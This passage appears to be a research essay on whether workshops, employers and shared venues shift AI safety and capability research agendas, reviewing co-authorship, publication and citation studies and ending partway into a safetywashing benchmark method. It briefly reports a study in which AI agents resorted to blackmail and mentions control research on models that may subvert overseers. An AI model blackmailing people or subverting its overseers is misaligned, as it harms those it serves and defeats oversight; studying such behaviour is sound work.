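Of the pairs who shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms, an increase of 75%. The counts are small: nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues would have expected about eleven without any effect. The result is significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the model. The organisers also randomised where each poster stood within a room, and being immediate neighbours made no significant difference.

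Lane and colleagues followed participants' publications for another six years. On average, pairs who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than pairs who hadn't. But talking to each other led to about 1.2 extra joint papers for pairs whose medical fields partly overlapped, and about one fewer for pairs from the same field.

The sizes of these effects aren't credible. Only 1.9% of pairs had partly overlapping fields, and the confidence interval for their gain includes zero. The loss for same-field pairs is hard to believe because the average pair in the study wrote only 0.03 papers together in six years. A similar model in the same study estimates minus 2.2 citations between same-field scientists who talked, which is impossible. Some loss is still plausible, since two scientists who discover that they are competitors may prefer not to work together.

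The experiment also provides some evidence that meetings can change research topics. Of the same-room pairs, 21% published in specialist imaging journals, compared with 6% of the different-room pairs. Everyone had expressed interest in an imaging grant and heard the same introduction, so neither prior interest nor the money explains the gap. When pairs with a moderate number of research topics in common talked, the share of their later keywords that came from the other person rose from 4.1% to 7.7%. Talking made little difference to pairs with very many or very few topics in common. These are a few comparisons among many, and the gap in imaging journals has a p-value of about 0.025. Still, they are the best evidence in these studies that one short meeting can move people towards a subject the organisers chose.

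Contact lasted much longer at Jussieu. Between 1997 and 2014, asbestos work forced laboratories to move in five waves, often at short notice. A separate body ran the work, and the laboratories had little say in where they went. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. Catalini compared each pair before and after the move. The average pair had a 0.4% chance of publishing together in a given year. Sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. The increase did not appear until at least two years after the move.

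Catalini also measured how similar two laboratories' reference lists were, excluding their joint papers. After at least two years in the same building, neighbouring laboratories cited increasingly similar literature. Laboratories that the moves had separated kept collaborating about as often as before, but their reference lists became less similar. This is strong evidence that long contact changes research agendas, because the laboratories had little choice of neighbours and the effect goes beyond joint projects. It doesn't show which laboratory changed, however, because two reference lists grow more similar whether one laboratory moves towards the other or both move towards the middle.

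Proximity increased collaboration most among laboratories that had little in common beforehand, though this result is only weakly significant. Catalini attributes this to laboratories in similar areas already knowing about each other from journals and conferences. Campos and colleagues found a different pattern, perhaps because the length of contact differed. A few days at a conference may be enough to notice someone working on a related problem, while people from distant fields may need months of casual conversation to find anything to work on together.

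Forced mixing also disrupted collaboration between the laboratories it separated, and new neighbours made up for only part of the loss. During the moves, laboratories did a smaller share of their work with other laboratories on the campus and a larger share internally.

### What carries over to AI

Agent developers and safety researchers often work for different employers, and the collaborations the hurricane prevented were between institutions. Many of them also have partly overlapping interests. A researcher who studies attacks on web agents and an engineer who builds web agents know enough to understand each other but want different results. The Harvard findings tentatively suggest that such pairs gain the most from meeting. Two groups competing to publish the same interpretability method might gain nothing.

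If the lag at Jussieu applied to the two Montreal workshops of October 2025, new collaborations would start to appear in late 2027. The lag is probably shorter in AI, where researchers finish papers in months. But part of it is the time two people need to find a shared question and trust each other with it, and faster publishing doesn't obviously shorten that.

The Harvard experiment is some evidence that AI researchers need meetings as much as other scientists do, even though they post papers and code online and argue about them within days. Its participants had a searchable online directory of colleagues as well as the booklet, and sharing a room still seems to have made a difference.

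Employers are a bigger obstacle to applying these results. A chemist at Jussieu could start a project with the laboratory next door without asking a company's permission. An employee of an AI company may be unable to share a model or its training data, or even disclose that a problem exists. A conversation at a workshop could change what that person works on without producing a joint paper, and a study of co-authorship would miss that change.

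The groups in these studies also did not object to each other's success, whereas some safety researchers think faster capability progress is dangerous. A researcher with that view might learn at a workshop that their own method would make agents much better at long tasks, and decide not to mention it. Contact would then have made them more secretive, an effect none of these studies tested for.

More joint papers between the groups would be consistent with safetywashing, faster capability progress or better-grounded safety work. The experiments give reason to expect that contact has effects, but they can't show whether those effects are good.

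Organisers of agent workshops could run a version of the Harvard experiment cheaply by randomly assigning posters to separate rooms. One workshop would probably be too small. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs. If half of them shared a room, there would be about 44 joint projects at the Harvard rates, fewer than the 52 that gave Boudreau and colleagues a borderline result. Several workshops could pool their data. They could also track the topics of each participant's later papers, which would give them an outcome for everyone who keeps publishing instead of for a few dozen pairs.

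### Who writes papers with whom

Without such experiments, researchers have mapped existing collaborations. In 2026, social science PhD students at Columbia University published *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The network gives less weight to links from papers with many authors. On a paper with *n* authors, each link counts 1/√(*n* − 1), so a link counts 1 on a two-person paper and one third on a ten-person paper.

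More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, and academics and company researchers form separate clusters within it. To find the people who connect the network, the students calculated betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Authors with more than one affiliation across the papers make up less than 10% of the total but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile on this measure.

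Those two percentages can't both apply to a full quarter of the authors. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454 people, and 60% of them would be 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. Probably more than three quarters of the authors score zero, which would leave less than a quarter above the cut-off. Anyone with only one paper in the collection scores zero because all of their co-authors are already linked to each other. An author usually also needs two papers to appear under two affiliations. Some of the overlap between job-changers and connectors therefore arises because both have to have published at least twice. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would show how much of the overlap remains.

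Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind contributed more papers than any other institutions, but universities rank well above them in connections to other well-connected institutions. The students conclude that the companies are surprisingly insular. They also calculated how strongly institutions prefer partners of their own type, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means that they work only with their own type. The result was 0.087, so universities, companies and non-profits mix fairly freely when they collaborate with other institutions.

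The students call AI safety a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for settings where physicists and engineers managed to work together despite having different theories and aims. They say that institutions from different sectors trade knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy. If they are right, contact might spread methods and resources between groups while leaving each group's choice of problems largely alone, which would be a much smaller effect than the convergence at Jussieu. But the students' map is a co-authorship network with no information about money, computing power or autonomy, so it can't confirm their interpretation.

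Readers of the post objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students had picked the papers by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark works and checked their choices against reading lists and online forums. This method favours papers by famous authors, who tend to have many collaborators.

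The high rank of universities may also be partly an artefact. Fellowship programmes draw mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list the university where they study, so work done in or near industry can be credited to a university. The students accepted that they should compare their results with a larger, less selective collection. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared this would distort the picture of such a fragmented field.

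The map also leaves out capability research, so it can't show how often the two groups work together. One reader asked for a similar map of capability research. The students replied that this would make a richer comparison, but that a less closely related field would be a better test of whether the structure of AI safety is unusual.

Roytburg and Miller compared AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, not with agent-capability researchers. Their study is useful here mainly because they checked their results against randomised networks, which the Columbia students didn't report doing. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. They took this as a sign that communication between the fields depends on a small elite.

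They then kept the network as it was but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, and the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics, and would appear between almost any two groups in a network where a few people have very many co-authors. When they kept each author's number of collaborators but randomised who the collaborators were, the figure fell to 38.3%. This suggests that collaboration does cluster around certain people, but such clustering is common in science.

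Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the fields is fragile has the same weakness. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network, but also in both randomised ones. The abstract of the version they published in July 2026 no longer includes the claim that removing a few authors dramatically increases segregation.

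The distance between researchers gives better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. Even so, about half of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. A map of safety and capability researchers would likely have similar problems, since a few prolific professors will appear to bridge the groups however they are labelled, and many people will belong to both.

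### Employers and funders

Most of the authors with several affiliations in the Columbia network had changed jobs in mid-career. Shifts in agenda could therefore also be explained by researchers studying what their employers want. An employer largely decides which models a researcher can use, which results they may publish and what earns a promotion. An agent company that hires a safety researcher may both ask for work on agents and pay for a trip to an agent workshop. An outsider who saw only the workshop programme and a list of publications would think the workshop had caused the change.

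Even the hurricane study faced this problem, because universities had also planned to interview job candidates at the cancelled meeting. Campos and colleagues checked whether lost interviews, rather than lost conversations, could explain their result. They found that the proportion of candidates who got academic posts that year matched the years before and after, and they saw little sign that early-career researchers had left academia.

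Companies were drawing in AI researchers before the current interest in agents. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. By 2021 industry was also producing almost all of the largest models. This matters for safety research because some researchers in the field believe they need frontier models, the most capable of their time, to do useful work.

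Companies also fund outside researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations than unfunded ones, are more insular in what they cite and favour recent work. Top AI conferences also engage with them more. Companies may be drawing the field towards their own topics, but they may equally be choosing to fund groups whose topics are already popular. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The same selection problem arises when researchers choose workshops and when safety non-profits fund conference papers.

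Control over data may affect agendas more directly than grants do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies hold the data scientists need to study their products, fund much of that research, and may be regulated because of its findings. For agents, the most useful data would be records of what they do for real customers. Safety researchers need these records for their work to match how agents actually behave, but the company that owns them can refuse access, so a researcher who hopes to get access later has a reason to avoid questions that could embarrass the company. The article makes an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens.

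In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. They found that the companies' papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while their attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if working at a company grounded safety research in real use. Companies may study problems in deployed systems without publishing the results, so the finding concerns their public agenda, which is the only part outside researchers can build on.

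In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for safety topics that companies have reason to neglect. They sorted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach and considered what each company stood to gain from the work. They found few or no papers on the safety of systems in which several agents interact, and didn't expect the companies' incentives to study such systems to grow much. That forecast predates the surge in agent papers in 2025, and a company that sells teams of agents has a commercial reason to study how they fail. If company research on the subject has grown since the forecast, that commercial reason is at least as good an explanation as the workshops.

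Researchers may also acquire an agenda before anyone employs them. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members have spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A student might discover the field on a forum, follow its career advice and join an AI company with a list of research problems already in mind. If that person later meets an academic safety researcher at a workshop and they agree on what matters, it may be because they read the same forum. The institutions in the Columbia students' trading zone may therefore have less separate agendas than they appear to.

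An employer with both safety and capability teams is also a shared venue. Working in the same offices for years resembles the contact at Jussieu much more closely than a one-day workshop does, so the strongest evidence that contact changes agendas applies better to companies than to conferences. Catalini's measure doesn't show who moved towards whom, so we can't use it to predict whether the safety team would take up the agent team's problems or the reverse. That may depend on pay and promotion. If a company rewards work that improves its products, its safety researchers have a reason to choose problems whose solutions also make agents more useful. An employer can also give its safety researchers access that outsiders lack, as Anthropic did for Sam Bowman's sabotage study.

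Researchers who change employers but not the meetings they attend, or the reverse, could help separate the effects of the two. Xinyun Chen, for example, helped organise agent workshops in 2024 and 2026, and had moved to Meta by the second. If researchers who make such moves change topics soon afterwards, while colleagues who attend the same workshops but keep their jobs don't, the employer is the likelier cause. If academics without company funding who attend those workshops turn to agents sooner than similar academics who don't attend, that would be evidence that the meetings have an effect.

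## What publication and citation records show

Publication records cover far more people than any workshop and go back to a time when the two groups seldom mixed. In 2026 a team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, and counted 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety research.

### Counting safety papers

The model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, truthfulness, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capability. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the work.

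| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Workshops covering both agent capabilities and agent safety became common only in 2025, so they can't have started the rise. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 fits the dates better, since a researcher who changed topics in response might have had a paper accepted a year or so later.

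Silva found nearly the same share for 2025, 6.4%, in an overlapping set of ten conferences. The two counts are less independent than they look, because both relied on models from the DeepSeek family, used only titles and abstracts, and kept ordinary reliability research separate from safety. Silva also ran samples through a model from another family. The two models' labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep the paper as safety or ethics research, and for 85% on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper. Much of the 85% agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. The upward trend is therefore much more certain than the classification of any particular paper.

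A classifier's label may also differ from how the authors presented their work. In Silva's set, 37% of the safety abstracts don't mention any harm, and many interpretability papers are probably labeled as safety work because of their topic alone. Safetywashing concerns how work is presented, so growth in these counts is not evidence for or against it.

The study with the larger count also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but about 600 papers had a link over the whole period, which implies a share of roughly one third before 2026. The drop is probably real. The study couldn't retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers, but the share would stay below 20%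 even if all of them had a link. A bigger risk is that the list omits newer organisations.

Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside the established safety organisations. Contact with safety researchers may be drawing ordinary machine learning researchers into the field, but the same pattern would appear if newcomers had kept their old topics. Looking at newcomers' earlier papers would help to separate these cases. For example, moving from agent planning to the oversight of agents is a change of research problem, but a researcher who used to attack image classifiers and now attacks chatbots may have changed little except the target.

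### Which topics reach the conferences

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. These four topics make up 73% of the papers. Scheming and deception has 34 papers, and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, has 27. Control, which aims to get useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers, has nine.

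The 17 topics include multi-agent safety, with 45 papers, but no topic covers the safety of a single agent that uses tools. Silva's list has the same gap. A paper on browser agents that leak passwords would fall under red-teaming or safeguards, so neither count can show whether safety researchers have moved towards agents.

Reviewers may prefer topics that resemble ordinary machine learning. A paper on alignment training typically proposes a method and compares scores, which any reviewer at these conferences knows how to judge. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. A paper arguing that a future model might hide its goals is harder to assess this way. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) similarly suggested that the prestige of an earlier topic, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), might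 have led researchers to neglect related problems.

Another possible explanation is that the missing topics are published elsewhere. An annual review of technical safety research lists 22 outputs on control for 2025, more than twice the number of control papers that the three conferences accepted in eight years. This comparison is rough because the classifier may have labeled some control papers as monitoring, and a reader found invented titles in another part of the review. Publication elsewhere also does not explain why some topics still reach the conferences. Much interpretability research appears on forums and company blogs too, yet interpretability is the largest topic at the conferences.

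The two explanations overlap if authors don't submit papers they expect reviewers to reject. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so someone could run the same classifier over them and compare acceptance rates by topic. Reviewers' preferences would be a likely cause if authors submitted many control papers and few got in, but if authors hardly submitted any, the explanation would have to start with their choices about what to submit.

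A student who needs conference papers to get a job has a reason to study interpretability rather than scheming. The main conferences may therefore narrow the safety agenda while enlarging the field.

Safety papers also rarely use evidence from deployed systems, even though most are published alongside capability research. In Silva's data, 97.1% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, but only 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. The figures for ethics papers were 4.8% and 4.9%. Abstracts may omit such evidence, but that would affect both fields. These results suggest that sharing a conference isn't enough to ground safety research in how systems behave in practice.

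Limited access to models may be a third reason for the missing topics. A control method is hard to test on a model too weak to subvert anything, and most academics can't examine the internals of the newest models.

### The dispute over frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's belief that safety research needs frontier models as a major reason for its existence. It offers four arguments:

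- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.
- Researchers need to know how methods and problems change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence.

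Anthropic acknowledges that research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

The same year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise.

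Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that capability progress was "running vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment. This claim is about relative speed, so someone could accept it and still believe that frontier models help safety researchers. The opposite view is that theory and older models are enough for most important safety research, so new capabilities mainly add danger. The disagreement matters for proposals to pause AI development, because a pause would slow safety research if it depends on frontier models, but would otherwise give safety researchers time to catch up.

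*The Checklist*, a later statement from Anthropic's side, goes further than the 2023 post and calls staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority for the current period, subject to the company's safety commitments. It argues that the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if a training run failed or it missed a change in methods.

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 post, Matuschak objects that the post never discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees stand to gain from going faster, so a claim that they will resist doing so needs a long defence. Matuschak also asks why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. Both objections are reasons to look for evidence from outside the companies, though neither shows that frontier models are unnecessary.

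Anthropic's four arguments also support access to frontier models more directly than they support building them. An outside researcher can pay to query a frontier model but usually can't see its internal activity or test it before release. If paid queries are enough, safety researchers can work anywhere. Otherwise, many will have to work for or with companies that also do capability research, and those companies will influence what they study.

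### What 521 contributions needed

A 2026 analysis tested these positions on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, which its author took from three annual reviews of the field. A language model scored how far each contribution's central result depended on frontier models:

1. The result doesn't depend on experiments with AI models. One example is a paper that defines reward hacking formally and proves theorems about it.
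2. Smaller, older or specialised models were sufficient. One team, for instance, demonstrated a defence against unforeseen failures on models including Llama-2-7B.
3. More capable models strengthened the work, but the central finding also held on weaker ones. In a study of blackmail by AI agents, the experimenters tested leading models, but DeepSeek-R1, which the classifier counted as below the frontier, also resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials in the main scenario.
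4. The result required a frontier model. OpenAI's work on training its o1 model to reason about a written safety policy is one example.

The classifier scored 477 contributions but had too little information to score the other 44. The table gives the results for all of them, for the quarter with the most citations per year, and for those with and without an author who worked at a frontier AI company.

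| Contributions | Number | Score 1 or 2 | Score 3 (assisted) | Score 4 (dependent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scored | 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 96 | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Frontier company involved | 148 | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Other known affiliations | 280 | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Only 13 contributions required a frontier model. Even among those involving a frontier company, nearly half scored 1 or 2. The most cited contributions relied on stronger models more often, which gives Anthropic and Altman some support, but few of these contributions strictly needed a frontier model.

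Some of that difference may reflect who wrote the papers. Frontier companies were involved in 36.3% of contributions with known affiliations and 52.0% of the highly cited ones, and company papers generally attract more citations. Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI papers averaged 78 citations at the companies they studied and 22 at the universities. A well-known company's paper may draw attention because of the company's name, regardless of which model the paper used.

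The averages obscure large differences between subfields. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% of contributions scored 3. All 43 theory papers and 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers scored 1 or 2. Control and monitoring had the largest share of work that required a frontier model, but that share was only 8.9%, so a lack of frontier access is unlikely to be the main reason control is so rare at conferences.

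Access to a variety of models mattered more than exclusive access. Of 330 contributions with usable information, 64.2% used both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download, and 25.8% used only open models. Among the most cited contributions, those shares were 72.0% and 12.9%. Only 1.8% of the 330, about six contributions, relied solely on models internal to a company.

The analysis's author checked the model's scores against hand labels for only ten contributions, and five matched. The other five were all one level apart, between "sufficient" and "assisted", and the model gave the higher score in four of them, so the 32.9% is probably too high. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the accuracy of the 2.7% is untested.

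The author also rescored a sample of 100 with instructions that leaned towards one position or the other. With the instructions most favourable to the companies' view, 5% scored 4. None did with the default or least favourable instructions. Frontier dependence therefore looks rare whichever instructions are used. But the sample contained no such cases under the default instructions, so it can't show whether the original 13 would keep their scores.

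Selection bias is a more serious problem. Researchers without access to frontier models choose questions they can answer without them, so most published work would score 1 or 2 even if the most important questions required frontier models. The reviews also leave out unpublished work inside companies, where dependence on these models is probably greatest. The 64.4% applies only to research that people managed to do and publish, which may not be the research most needed.

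The scale also measures distance from the frontier at the time, so it doesn't reflect how much a contribution relied on earlier capability progress. Llama-2-7B was far from the frontier when the team tested its defence on it, but such a model was only possible after years of capability research. From 2019 to 2022, 88.0% of contributions scored 1 or 2. The share fell to 61.3% in 2023 and has barely moved since. The most likely explanation is that safety researchers began studying newly available, capable chat models, which would be a large change of agenda that required no shared workshop or conference. The results suggest that most safety research could follow some distance behind capability progress, but not that it could have done without that progress.

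Testing models behind the frontier can still make results misleading. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median paper's gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

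Most of these were not safety papers, and a result on an older model may still hold for newer ones. But a safety evaluation can mislead readers in the same way if they assume that results from last year's agent apply to this year's. A theorem about reward hacking doesn't go out of date as models change. The case for close contact with capability researchers is therefore stronger for people who evaluate models than for theorists.

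### What citation counts measure

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, these articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. ETO used a very broad definition of safety and warns that its classifier sometimes includes unrelated articles.

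An average citation count doesn't show who is citing whom. An article with 28 citations from other safety researchers counts the same as one with 28 from agent developers, although only the second suggests that ideas are moving between the groups. Averages also depend heavily on a few highly cited papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised their OpenAI total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters.

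Toner and Acharya, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, searched for safety keywords in CSET's map of science, which sorts papers into clusters by their citation links. They then read samples and kept the clusters in which at least 40% of papers looked relevant. The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters. One of the eight, almost entirely about adversarial examples, contained 4,406 papers.

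Reward learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of following a fixed objective, appeared in clusters of robotics research. Much of that work seemed to aim at making robots more responsive to their users, and Toner and Acharya found it hard to classify as safety research. Capability researchers were therefore working on at least one problem that safety researchers care about long before the two groups shared agent workshops.

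*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was aimed at machine learning researchers, but the other most-cited works in its citation cluster were books about the future of AI by Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and Hans Moravec. This suggests that, five years after publication, citations still linked the paper closely to general debate about AI risk, although the cluster also contained some technical research.

CSET's clusters aren't suitable for measuring how much safety and capability research have mixed, because Toner and Acharya dropped clusters with few safety papers, where safety papers appear alongside capability papers. For example, they excluded a cluster on language processing in which about 16% of papers seemed relevant to interpretability. The brief also dates from February 2022, before ChatGPT and most of the growth in safety papers.

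### Whether the two groups cite each other

No published study seems to have measured how often safety and capability papers cite each other. The study that counted 55,794 papers lists citation flow as possible future work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits Roytburg and Miller with finding "citation homophily", a tendency to cite one's own community. But they measured co-authorship, partly because they considered citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive one another's ideas.

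The closest substitute for direct evidence is a study of interpretability research. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a graph of 185,384 papers around two language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023. They grouped interpretability with other analysis of how models behave, and found that most citations to papers in this group came from outside it. Papers on other topics at these conferences also received many outside citations, which weakens the finding as evidence of strong influence.

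Mosbach and colleagues also found that other researchers cited the best-known interpretability papers mostly as background, but cited the best-known papers on other topics mostly for their methods. Of the 50 most cited papers on other topics, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. But among the non-interpretability papers that interpretability work did highly influence, more than a third proposed new methods.

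In a survey of 138 people in the field, most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without interpretability and analysis research. Half named better model capabilities as one reason this research matters. Yet 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large language models, and interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

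These results suggest that one safety-related subfield has somewhat accelerated capabilities. However, much of the research in the sample had no safety aim, and the data end in 2023, before most of the work on agents.

A study of safety and capability papers could use the existing classification. A researcher would collect the references in capability papers, count how many go to safety papers, and divide by the number expected if authors cited at random:

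ratio = (references to safety papers ÷ all references) ÷ (safety papers ÷ all papers available to cite)

Suppose safety papers make up 8.3% of the literature and a sample of capability papers contains 10,000 references. By chance, 830 would go to safety papers. If only 415 do, capability researchers cite safety papers half as often as they would by chance, a ratio of 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the share of safety papers used to calculate the expected number of references. The 8.3% share in the conference data is for 2026, but papers mostly cite earlier work. From 2019 to 2025, safety papers made up 1,329 of 43,815 papers, or 3.0%. At that share, chance would predict about 303 references, and the same 415 would give a ratio of nearly 1.4, which would suggest unusual interest in safety instead of a divide. A careful study would therefore compute the expected number separately for each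 year.

Chance is also a strict baseline for citations between fields, because every field prefers its own papers. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) instead compares fields with one another. It takes the share of language-processing papers' citations that went to a given field and subtracts the average share that all 23 fields in its data sent there. Language-processing papers cited psychology 5.0 percentage points less than the average field did, even though psychology was their third most cited field outside computer science. A similar study of safety could compare how often papers on agents, computer vision, robotics and machine learning theory cite safety research. If agent papers cited it much more than the others did, the link would be specific to agents.

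A citation count should include both safety papers that cite capability papers and capability papers that cite safety papers. It should also separate background citations from those that mark the use of a method, because a capability paper that cites safety research only in a sentence about possible risks is no evidence that safety research accelerated capability work. Testing the effect of a shared workshop would also require a comparison group of people who didn't attend. Wahle and colleagues published their code, which provides much of the groundwork.

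Even this study would miss research that companies don't publish. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up progress. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. An engineer who reads a safety paper and uses its method in a commercial agent may never write a paper that cites it. Citations therefore probably understate how much safety research contributes to capability, especially at the companies with the most capable models.

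## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

A research agenda includes a standard for judging success, which in machine learning is usually a benchmark score. Some safety benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order as tests of general ability. A team can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then present the gain as safety progress.

### The word "safetywashing"

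Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" on 1 July 2022, in a post on the online forum LessWrong. He modelled it on greenwashing, citing the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected more people to present their projects as helpful to AI alignment as the field attracted more money and attention. One start-up was already training models to operate every software interface in the world and calling this the "safest path to general intelligence".

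The word "safety-washing" may have been in use by 2018. One commenter remembered hearing it often that year, mostly on Twitter, while working on AI ethics. Another, who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, worried less that people would deceive others than that they would deceive themselves, because people who sincerely care about safety can convince themselves that useless work is helping. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists some tactics companies might use, such as choosing a convenient idea of safety or confusing safety with other attractive qualities.

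The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect because researchers can measure a company's emissions but disagree about what would make AI safer. An accusation of safetywashing may therefore be a disagreement about research priorities. Dan Hendrycks responded to Scholl's post by recommending a questionnaire in which authors explain how their paper reduces extreme risks. Another commenter predicted that authors would treat it as a formality, since they could find an argument connecting almost any AI paper to safety.

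In a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, replaced such arguments with a measurement. Scholl used "safetywashing" to describe misleading behaviour, but Ren and colleagues apply it to any technique that people mistake for safety research, whatever its developers intended. They measure only how easily someone could use a given benchmark to make a capability gain look like safety progress.

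### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single score for general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then standardised each column, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the others:

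*z*ᵢⱼ = (score of model *i* on benchmark *j* − mean of column *j*) ÷ standard deviation of column *j*

The capability score is a weighted sum of a model's standardised results:

capability scoreᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many related measurements. The first principal component is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that spreads the models' scores as widely as possible. It captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and, in a separate analysis, 78.3% among 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants.

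The final step compares the capability scores with the models' results on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. The capabilities correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between the two. If *n* models have no tied scores, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models have these ranks, with 5 the best:

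| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety benchmark X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety benchmark Y | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

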